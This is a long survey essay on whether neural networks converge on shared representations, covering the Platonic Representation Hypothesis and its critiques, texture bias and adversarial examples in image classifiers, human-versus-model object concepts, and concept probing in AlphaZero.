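Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, even if they have different training tasks and learn from different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly work out what casts them.

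### What rose with scale

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training task and data. They grouped the models by how well they did on a range of visual tasks, and measured how similarly the models in each group arranged a set of photographs. The models in the most capable group were the most alike.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision models, which received images from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images. However, the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. They left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

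They offered three explanations for convergence:

- **More tasks:** fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so networks that learn to do more have fewer options.
- **More capacity:** if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it.
- **Simplicity:** networks tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger ones.

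These reasons might explain why networks become alike, but not why the result should reflect reality. For that, Huh and colleagues described an idealised world in which events happen one after another. One kind of network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b approaches, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

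Here P(a, b) is the probability that the two appear together. If cups and saucers each appear 10% of the time and appear together 5% of the time, the ratio is 5, so the network represents them as similar. If every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and each identifies the event, the probabilities are the same for images as for captions. Both networks therefore learn the same similarities.

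Real observations don't meet this condition. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggested that the information two kinds of data share limits how closely the networks' representations can match. In line with this, more detailed captions raised the scores.

### Two measures and five things

Researchers can't simply compare two networks unit by unit, because the order of the units is arbitrary and one network may have more of them. They compare how each network arranges the same items instead. Suppose three very small networks each represent five things by a single number:

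| Network | Cat | Dog | Bicycle | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −5 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| B | −8 | −7 | 24 | −4 | −5 |
| C | −8 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 10 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap, a local measure, finds each item's k closest items in both networks and calculates what share of them match. For example, when k = 1, the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours in network A, as are the car and lorry, and the bicycle's nearest neighbour is the car. B has the same nearest neighbours, so the overlap between A and B is 1. In C, only two of the five items, the cat and the lorry, keep the nearest neighbour they have in A, so the overlap between A and C is 0.4.

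Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. It lists the similarity of every pair of items in each network, after subtracting the average position, and calculates how closely the two lists match. When each item has only one number and the numbers average zero, as here, the formula is

CKA = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

For A and B, this is 32² / (126 × 730), or about 0.01. For A and C, it is 150² / (126 × 190), or about 0.94. A and B have the same nearest neighbours but very different overall layouts, mostly because the bicycle is far from everything else in B. A and C have similar layouts, but most of their nearest neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues based their main results on neighbour overlap with k = 10, and found only a weak trend with CKA.

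### How alike unrelated networks look

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. CKA adds up squared correlations between the values in one network and those in the other. In a limited sample, even unrelated values correlate slightly by chance, and the squares of these correlations can't cancel out because they are never negative. The score that unrelated networks get by chance therefore grows with the ratio of width to the number of items.

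Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA when items are paired at random:

average chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of items, and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which each varies substantially. In the five-item example both are 1, so the chance level is 0.25. With 1,024 items and an effective dimension of 500 for both networks, the chance level is about 0.49.

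Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, and k of them are its nearest neighbours in the second network. If the networks are unrelated, each of the item's nearest neighbours in the first network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among those k, so the expected overlap is also k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and 1,024 items, this is just under 0.01, however wide the networks are.

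The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. With more comparisons, the best score tends to be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both causes by shuffling the pairs. They kept each network's activity as it was but matched each image with a random caption, then calculated the score again. They used the same shuffle for every layer and again took the best match, so the baseline included the effect of searching. After many shuffles, they set a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceeded. If the original score, s, is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. Otherwise, it is (s − τ) / (1 − τ). For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold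 of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They then repeated the comparison of Wikipedia images and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. So most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. More capable models still agreed more about which items are near each other, but they didn't agree about how far apart those items are.

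Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker, since two networks with identical layouts would also have identical neighbourhoods, but the reverse isn't true.

### Near in what sense?

An item's local neighbours need not be very similar to it. Among only 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among many more images and captions. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of vision models and pairs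 of language models still had overlaps of between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

When Koepke and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of items, the overlap between images and captions stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved the match, but there was little improvement beyond 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that better scores on reasoning tests no longer went with a closer match to the vision model. They didn't test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

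Shi and colleagues attribute the falling overlap at least partly to the change of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger set are closer together and harder to rank. But their measurements also suggest a real difference between the representations. Each time they doubled the number of images, the typical overlap fell by about a third between a vision model and a language model, by about 14% between two vision models, and by about 1% between two language models that differed only in the random choices made in training.

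In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea that only local structure converges. They connected all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap rose with the models' ability, even after calibration, so they concluded that global structure converges too. They also gave each shared link or neighbour less credit the more its length differed between the networks. When a 10% difference in length cut the credit by about 60%, total scores fell by a similar amount and the trend with ability weakened.

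The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the five-item example, networks A and B share three of their four links, and all three join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by real vision and language models. The trees therefore provide little independent evidence about global structure.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration that had removed the trend in CKA. When researchers search for the best layer, the layers with the highest effective dimension set the threshold, which can rise faster with model size than the score does. For one family of language models, calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, although that family had only three model sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, calibration did not change the trend's sign in any of the four families. They concluded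 that global convergence remains an open question.

Even their results for fixed layers depended on how they prepared the data. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values before comparing networks. Without this step, the trends at one model family's middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the evidence that larger models become more alike is less secure than the evidence that vision and language models share broad categories.

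Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their model, each item has a small set of attributes, such as "animal" and "pet", that are the same for every network, but each network weights them differently. Cats and dogs share many attributes, so any good network places them close together, although the exact distance varies. Bangachev and colleagues tested this by breaking each network's activity down into a few active features per item. Networks often matched better on these features than on the original activity.

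### Networks that have learned nothing

A shared design can also make networks' representations similar. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and avoiding popular misconceptions. The average similarity (CKA) between the trained models' representations was 0.612. For untrained versions with random weights, it was 0.864. The researchers concluded that much of the similarity comes from the models' design, and that training makes their representations less similar.

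Usama and Chang didn't calibrate these figures by shuffling, and width alone could account for much of a high CKA. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the same paper's averages of 0.83 to 0.90 for trained models on easy and hard problems. But width can't explain the neighbour overlap, because chance is below 0.01 with 800 problems and k = 5. The overlap was 0.592 for the untrained models and 0.435 for the trained ones.

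Untrained networks may agree because they all receive the same text. Even random calculations can give similar results for similar inputs, so two problems that share most of their words may stay close together in every network. If so, a high score between untrained networks doesn't mean that they share any concepts. Nor does a lower score after training mean that they have lost any, since training could replace agreement based on wording with weaker agreement based on meaning.

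Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Convergence is therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy, because networks may share a mistake, as two people do when they look at the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Translating without a dictionary

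Researchers can try to convert one network's representations into another's instead of measuring how similar they are. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to encode a piece of text. Koepke and colleagues cite Jha and colleagues (2025), who translated embeddings between models without any examples of the same text encoded by both.

The method relies on cycle consistency, which means that an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started. This alone isn't enough, because a translator could turn "cat" into "car" on the way out and reverse the mistake on the way back. The overall shape of the embeddings has to rule out such errors. In network A, for example, the gaps between the five things from left to right are 1, 5, 4 and 3. If five unlabelled points in another network had the same gaps, you could work out which was the cat, even if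 the order was reversed.

Successful translation is stronger evidence of shared structure than a modest similarity score, because a translator needs enough structure to identify individual texts. But both models encode text, so this doesn't show that a network with different senses would share that structure. Koepke and colleagues argue that matching models without paired examples has worked only in restricted settings, and that the results don't extend to realistic collections of images and text.

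### A shared world, shared records or a shared design

A shared design probably explains some of the similarity between language models. But it can't by itself explain why an image network's representation of a photograph resembles a language network's representation of the caption. The photograph and the caption share no pixels or words, and two untrained networks would be unlikely to represent them similarly, so the resemblance must come from what the networks learned.

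Networks that arrive at the same representation may have learned it from the world, but they may also have picked up human categories that were already in their training data. People took the photographs, usually from about head height, and chose subjects they found interesting. They also wrote the text, mostly about things between the size of a crumb and the size of a city. Huh and colleagues found that networks arrange colours similarly whether they learn from text or from photographs. But people wrote the text, and engineers designed the cameras to suit human eyes, so the similarity may come from human colour vision.

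Some evidence supports this explanation. Koepke and colleagues expect networks trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) as showing that overlap in data and tasks makes networks similar. Bangachev and colleagues found that models agree more about common words than rare ones, but this could happen whether the concepts are real patterns or human conventions, since a network can learn more about either from more examples. Huh and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds were possible.

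The main reply is that human records are still records of the world. Photographers may choose to photograph dogs, but they don't decide that a dog's legs move with its body. Broader data should also remove the quirks of any one source. A network that had to predict text, photographs, radar and every available scientific measurement would have fewer workable representations than one that predicted only captions. This is a good reason to expect networks to agree on patterns that appear in many kinds of data, as natural latents do. It is a weaker reason to expect them to agree on which patterns get the most attention, because a network with limited capacity will concentrate on whatever its data contain most often.

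An experiment could separate these explanations by training networks of several designs on three kinds of data:

- photographs and text from the internet;
- video from ordinary cameras at randomly chosen places and times, without captions;
- recordings from sensors unlike human senses, such as sonar and chemical detectors.

Researchers would then give each network recordings of the same new scenes, in the form it was trained on. They would measure neighbour overlap at layers chosen in advance, using shuffled pairs and untrained networks as baselines, and repeat the test with larger networks and more data.

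| If similarity comes mainly from | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| the world | agreement between all three groups grows with size and data, including on details |
| human records | the internet-trained networks agree with each other, but much less with the other two groups, however large they all are |
| shared design | networks of the same design agree whatever data they learned from |

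The random cameras matter because they use the same kind of sensor as the cameras that took the internet photographs. If only the sonar networks differed, the reason might be that sonar can't detect colour. If the random-camera networks differed as well, human choices about what to record would be the more likely cause. All three explanations could be partly right, in which case the experiment would show how much each contributes.

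### What a shared arrangement is about

Even a perfect match wouldn't show what the networks represent. The five positions in network A could also be those of five villages along a road, so a second network could have exactly the same positions but represent villages. CKA and neighbour overlap don't reveal the difference, because the researchers decide how to pair the items in one network with those in the other.

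*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without an account of what gives a representation its content, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for representations. It recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models have similar structures but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues define it, isn't a representation, so networks' representations couldn't converge on it.

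A defender could answer that a large, irregular arrangement is unlikely to fit two subjects equally well. Five villages might happen to match five animals and vehicles, but a million villages are unlikely to match a million photographs. This helps settle which items correspond, but two networks could still agree because both track what people would write about a scene instead of what is in it. Similarly, the reporter in the SmartVault might describe where a person would believe the diamond is instead of where it actually is.

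How a network uses a representation provides further evidence. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from one model's activity whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the relevant directions from a model's activity, only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers changed. In Othello, by contrast, when one disc in the network's internal board was changed, the network's predicted moves changed to match, which is much better evidence that the activity was about the disc.

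## Everyday objects: how networks and people sort them

Networks can resemble each other and still sort the world differently from people. Two early studies of networks that label photographs found large differences of this kind. Results from later studies, mostly of models that handle language, have been more mixed.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

A picture of a cat covered in elephant skin still looks like a cat to nearly everyone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used such pictures to test whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. They used a program that redraws one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle or chair. The researchers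 gave the same pictures to four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

These were the results, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

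One reason networks prefer texture is that it is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. A network given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and not how they fitted together, had the right category among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that fur no longer indicated a cat. When they trained ResNet-50 on the repainted images, it chose shape over texture 81% of the time. The network's design hadn't changed, so the original preference for texture must have come largely from the data.

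Shape also remained more useful than texture when the style of the pictures changed. After training on ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of repainted images. After training on repainted images, it did so for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. Texture and shape are both real patterns in ImageNet, but the classifiers had come to rely on texture and the people on shape, just as Jones and Brown relied on different patterns in their series.

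These classifiers are old, and at least one newer model has no fixed preference of this sort. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes a test in which a model picked the odd one out from a group containing one object with a unique shape and another with a unique colour. The model nearly always picked one of those two, but it favoured shape more strongly in groups of three than in larger groups, and the researchers found no obvious reason. Researchers are still looking for ways to encourage a shape bias in the older type of network, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

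### Patterns that people can't see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network misclassify it. The change is often too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alterations exploit patterns that help to classify new images correctly. Many researchers had suspected that the errors came from accidental details that networks had memorised during training.

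Their main experiment worked as follows:

1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Alter the pixels very slightly until a trained network classifies the photograph as a cat. To a person it still looks like the same dog.
3. Label it "cat", and do the same for every other photograph in the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

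To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes. Yet the new network learned to classify ordinary photographs:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten categories) | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with categories chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong category for every dog, and so on | 43.7% | 64.4% |

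The last row is the most convincing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will label ordinary dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 43.7% must come from something the tiny alterations added.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature more broadly than interpreters of networks usually do, as any number that one can calculate from an image. Suppose there are two categories, and y is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over all images x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an opponent has made the most damaging small change, δ, to each image:

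average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

For example, a feature that measures the shape of the ears and another that measures a faint pattern of pixels might both have an average of 0.5. If the worst invisible change lowers the first average to 0.4 and the second to −0.3, the ears still indicate the right category, but the pixels now indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards a network only for the average without such changes, so it doesn't favor ears over pixels.

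Networks also share these patterns with each other. An alteration designed to fool one network often fools others, even ones with a different design. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network. So agreement between networks can include patterns that people don't use at all.

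Not every adversarial example works in this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are small details that look meaningless in isolation but accompany features people recognise, while others are accidents of how a dataset was assembled. People may also perceive some of what networks respond to. Buckner cites experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw meaningless images that networks had confidently labelled, and guessed the labels better than chance.

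### Green, grue and lens flares

Buckner compares the invisible patterns with a puzzle by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before the start of 2050 or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The first fact suggests that emeralds will be green in 2051, but the second suggests they will be blue. Nobody accepts the second prediction, but it is hard to explain why, because the same observations support both.

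We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (blue before 2050, green afterwards) would define "green" as "grue before 2050 and bleen afterwards", so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Description length alone doesn't settle which word is better either, because "emeralds are grue" is as short in their language as "emeralds are green" is in ours. Goodman called predicates that we can safely extend to new cases "projectible". He concluded that "green" is more projectible than "grue" only because we have long used it.

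Quine argued that evolution shaped our sense of which things are similar, since ancestors who tracked green did better than they would have by tracking grue. This gives us some reason to trust the categories that come naturally to us. But it doesn't show that they are the only ones that work, and Quine expected mature sciences to move away from our inborn sense of similarity.

A network that receives only pixels, with no date, can't learn "grue", because it must classify the same pixels the same way in 2049 and 2051. The invisible patterns are more serious alternatives to our categories. A dog's visible shape and the invisible pattern for "dog" occur together in ordinary photographs, as green and grue do before 2050, but not in the altered photographs. Unlike "grue", the invisible patterns have also correctly predicted something that the familiar category did not.

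Such success might suggest that the patterns are real features of dogs that our eyes miss, but Buckner thinks they could also be artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about the position and brightness of the lights, but the lens helped produce the flare, which isn't part of the scene. Buckner also recalls cycling through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably gave him the visual disturbance of a migraine. The disturbance perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, but it wasn't a feature of the trees.

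A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Accuracy on new photographs doesn't settle whether a pattern is real or an artefact, because Ilyas and colleagues' test photographs came from the same collections as their training photographs. Any artefact of how the images were collected or processed would have helped with both.

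This exposes a gap in Dennett's test for real patterns. A lens flare is a real pattern in a photograph, since mentioning it shortens the description of the pixels, but most people want to know about the thing photographed. Buckner suggests checking whether many different methods find the same feature, and whether people can use it to change the thing itself. Taking medicine to prevent the migraine would have changed nothing in the forest. For the invisible patterns, researchers could photograph the same dogs with different cameras, then trim the dogs' fur and photograph them again. A pattern that changed with the camera would probably be an artefact, while one that changed with the fur would be about the dogs.

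These tests also suggest what makes a category suitable for induction. Someone who recognises a dog by its outline can predict that it will bark, feel warm and chase a ball, none of which she used to recognise it. "Grue" adds no such predictions to those "green" already supports. A pattern of pixels that people can't see can also be used to predict barking, but only from photographs that nobody has tampered with. People can find a dog's shape by touch as well as sight, which makes it a better basis for a concept that has to work in new situations.

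Buckner suggests that networks that predict how proteins fold may rely on complicated patterns spread across the whole molecule, and that these patterns might be real even if scientists can't understand them. If scientists could use the patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that they are real.

### Choosing the odd one out

A category label reveals little about how someone organises objects, so psychologists show people three things and ask which is least like the other two. *Centaur* (2024), which introduced a language model trained to predict human behaviour, includes a sample of these choices. Shown a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, one person chose the pug. The same person faced a harder choice between a prune, nail polish and a diskette, and chose the diskette.

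The third object changes which properties are relevant. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but not if it is wine.

Researchers can work backwards from many such choices to the properties behind them. They give each object a list of weights, one for each property, with no negative numbers. The similarity of two objects, s, is the sum of the products of their weights. The probability of pairing objects i and j, and so rejecting k, is

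exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose the only properties are "food" and "drink". The weights, invented for this example, are 2 and 0 for a tomato, 1 and 2 for both milk and wine, and 0 and 0 for a table. The tomato and the milk then have a similarity of 2. If the third object is the table, the formula predicts that people will pair the tomato with the milk 79% of the time. If the third object is the wine, it predicts that they will do so less than 5% of the time, because the milk and the wine have a similarity of 5.

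A program adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the choices as well as possible, while keeping most of the weights close to zero. The program isn't given the properties in advance, so researchers name each one afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest weights for it.

People often disagree about the odd one out, so even a perfect model of the typical person would predict an individual's choice only about two-thirds of the time. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. Guessing would be right one third of the time.

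### Too visual or not visual enough

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models 4.7 million of these problems, covering 1,854 everyday objects. More than 12,000 people had already judged the same sets of three. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers then found 66 dimensions, or properties, behind each model's choices and compared them with 66 that other researchers had found for people.

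People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Du and colleagues counted 38 of the 66 dimensions as common to all three, but they required a correlation of only 0.2, so one dimension could account for as little as 4% of the variation in the other. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

Some dimensions, such as red, white, black and tubular, appeared only for people. The models had some narrower categories instead. For example, GPT-3.5 separated wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, but may treat both simply as food when they compare objects.

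Models and people also differed in how many properties they used for each object. To keep 95–99% of the accuracy in predicting choices, the researchers needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini. GPT-3.5's sorting therefore takes fewer numbers to describe, but it leaves out details that affect people's choices. GPT-3.5 ignored colour, which is unsurprising because dictionary-style descriptions seldom mention it. Gemini had no specific dimension for red or black even though it received photographs.

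An older image classifier differed from people in the opposite direction. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, one of the networks that had relied more on texture than on shape. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so for each set of three images, they counted the two that produced the most similar activity in one of its last layers as its choice. From 20 million such choices they found 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

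Two experts judged whether each dimension was about appearance, meaning or a mixture. People relied mostly on dimensions about meaning, while the network relied much more on appearance, and the researchers found the same bias in four other networks. People's choices therefore look more visual than a language model's but more conceptual than an image classifier's. VGG-16 preferred texture, but it also had dimensions for round, box-like and tubular things, which suggests that it had learned something about shape. Even where its dimensions seemed to match human ones, a direct comparison showed that the match was only approximate.

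The way researchers obtain a model's choices can affect such findings. Du and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2-VL, on 48 objects. Its pattern of similarities correlated with people's at 0.70 when they asked it for the odd one out, but at only 0.42 when they worked out its choices from the activity of its visual part, as Mahner and colleagues had done with VGG-16. A model may therefore contain information that brings its answers closer to ours, even if a simple measurement of its activity doesn't reveal it.

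How closely a language model's concepts appear to match people's can also depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared lists of features, choices among three objects and ratings of how similar pairs of objects are. Similarities based on a language model's choices among three objects accounted for 80% of the variation in similarities based on people's choices, but only 69% of the variation in people's ratings of pairs. The researchers concluded that people's concepts stay consistent from task to task, while the language model's do not.

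### Training on human judgments

If networks lack some of the distinctions people make, training can add them. But people have judged only a small number of images, while modern networks learn from millions. To address this, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained a "teacher" network to imitate the human choices in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025). The teacher predicted 61.7% of choices it hadn't seen, against a ceiling of 66.7%.

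They then used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into meaningful groups and to generate as many new judgments as they needed. They trained other networks, the students, on these judgments to teach them to compare things at several levels, as people do. To a person, two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a terrier, and any two dogs are more alike than a dog and a lorry. The students' scores on the human choices rose by 21% to 74% relative to their original values, and they also improved on ordinary tests of image recognition.

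This shows that networks can learn our way of sorting objects, but not that they would have developed it without human input. The teacher model got its categories from people, so the students' agreement with us is no more independent of human influence than a language model's.

E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach models people's reasons as well as their choices. For each set of three objects, they removed each of the 66 human dimensions in turn to see which had the greatest effect on the predicted choice. Another language model wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the explanations and choices together. They tested the models on about 450,000 new sets:

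| Number of weights | Answered immediately | Reasoned first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

All these scores are well below the estimated ceiling of 68.7%. Asking the models to reason first made much more difference than their size did. When E and colleagues told the smallest model which dimension had mattered most, its score fell from 53.4% to 49.0%, although Du and colleagues had expected that telling a model which property to consider would bring its choices closer to people's. The model may have needed practice in applying the dimension, or a single dimension may have been too crude a summary of why people chose as they did.

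The training had mixed effects on other abilities. The largest model's score rose from 53.2% to 57.6% on one general test and fell from 87.4% to 83.9% on another.

### Which differences shrink with scale

A 2023 study by Muttenthaler and others, cited by E and colleagues, found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched people's choices, while its training data and training objective mattered much more. This suggests that the remaining differences don't come mainly from a lack of capacity. The newer results fit this, but they are a weak test of size, because the 30-billion-weight model uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time. These studies did not test the leading models of 2026.

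*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies, several of which found that larger language models predicted the scans better. This may be partly because larger models represent each input with more numbers, which makes it easier to fit almost anything. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words did nearly as well as those trained on billions.

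There is also no reason to expect a larger network to drop the patterns that people can't see, since it has the capacity to use more of them. Changing the training data has a clearer effect, as the repainted photographs showed.

Sensory differences between models and people seem likely to shrink more with new kinds of input than with more text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of language models. The models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or bodily movement, but not those that do. Gemini also matched people more closely than GPT-3.5 did, which suggests that pictures help, although the two models differed in other ways. But Gemini still had no dimension for red, so a model that receives sensory information may not give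 it the importance people do.

The effects of bodily needs are harder to establish. One of the human dimensions was "disgusting", and disgust helps keep people away from things that could make them ill. Gemini's closest match was a dimension for insects, which also corresponded to the human dimension for animals. We might expect this from a system that had learned what disgusts people but had no need to avoid it. But this is only one dimension, and the researchers didn't test this explanation.

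Concepts may also depend on how serious different errors are. A standual image classifier receives the same penalty for mistaking an edible mushroom for a lorry as for mistaking it for a poisonous mushroom, but these errors have different consequences for someone looking for food. None of these studies varied the penalties, so their influence on concepts is conjecture. Making a network larger wouldn't change the penalties, because developers set them when they choose how to train it. That choice can matter, since Ilyas and colleagues found that a network relied less on patterns people can't see when they penalised it for the errors that small alterations could cause.

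## Chess concepts that people lacked

Networks that learn from people's photographs and text may share human concepts only because of that data. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. The Othello network learned from random games but was trained only to predict legal moves, whereas AlphaZero was trained to win and became better at chess than any person. If AlphaZero has a concept such as king safety, it didn't learn it from people. It may also have useful concepts that no player has thought of.

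AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs the expected result of the game and a probability for each possible move. The search program uses those outputs to explore a tree of moves and replies before choosing a move. In training, AlphaZero plays itself, and the training program adjusts the network to predict how those games ended and which moves the search favored. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better games for the network to learn from.

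### Looking for what players already knew

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network, which required an exact formula for each concept. Stockfish 8, an older type of chess program, provided formulas for king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and other things its programmers thought important. The researchers wrote 116 more, for features such as forks and pins. They calculated each concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained linear probes to read these values from the network's activity, layer by layer and at many points in the network's training. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, but the researchers penalized the probes' weights so that the probes used only a small fraction of them.

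For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers. They could read many concepts more accurately from the network's activity than from the board. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe halfway through the network could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. The same kind of probe did very badly early in training, so the network must have learned this information. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead even without the search.

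The concepts appeared in a rough order. McGrath and colleagues measured how well each concept predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter to that estimate at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, when many concepts also became easier to read with probes. AlphaZero adopted standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the piece values it implicitly used were close to those that beginners learn.

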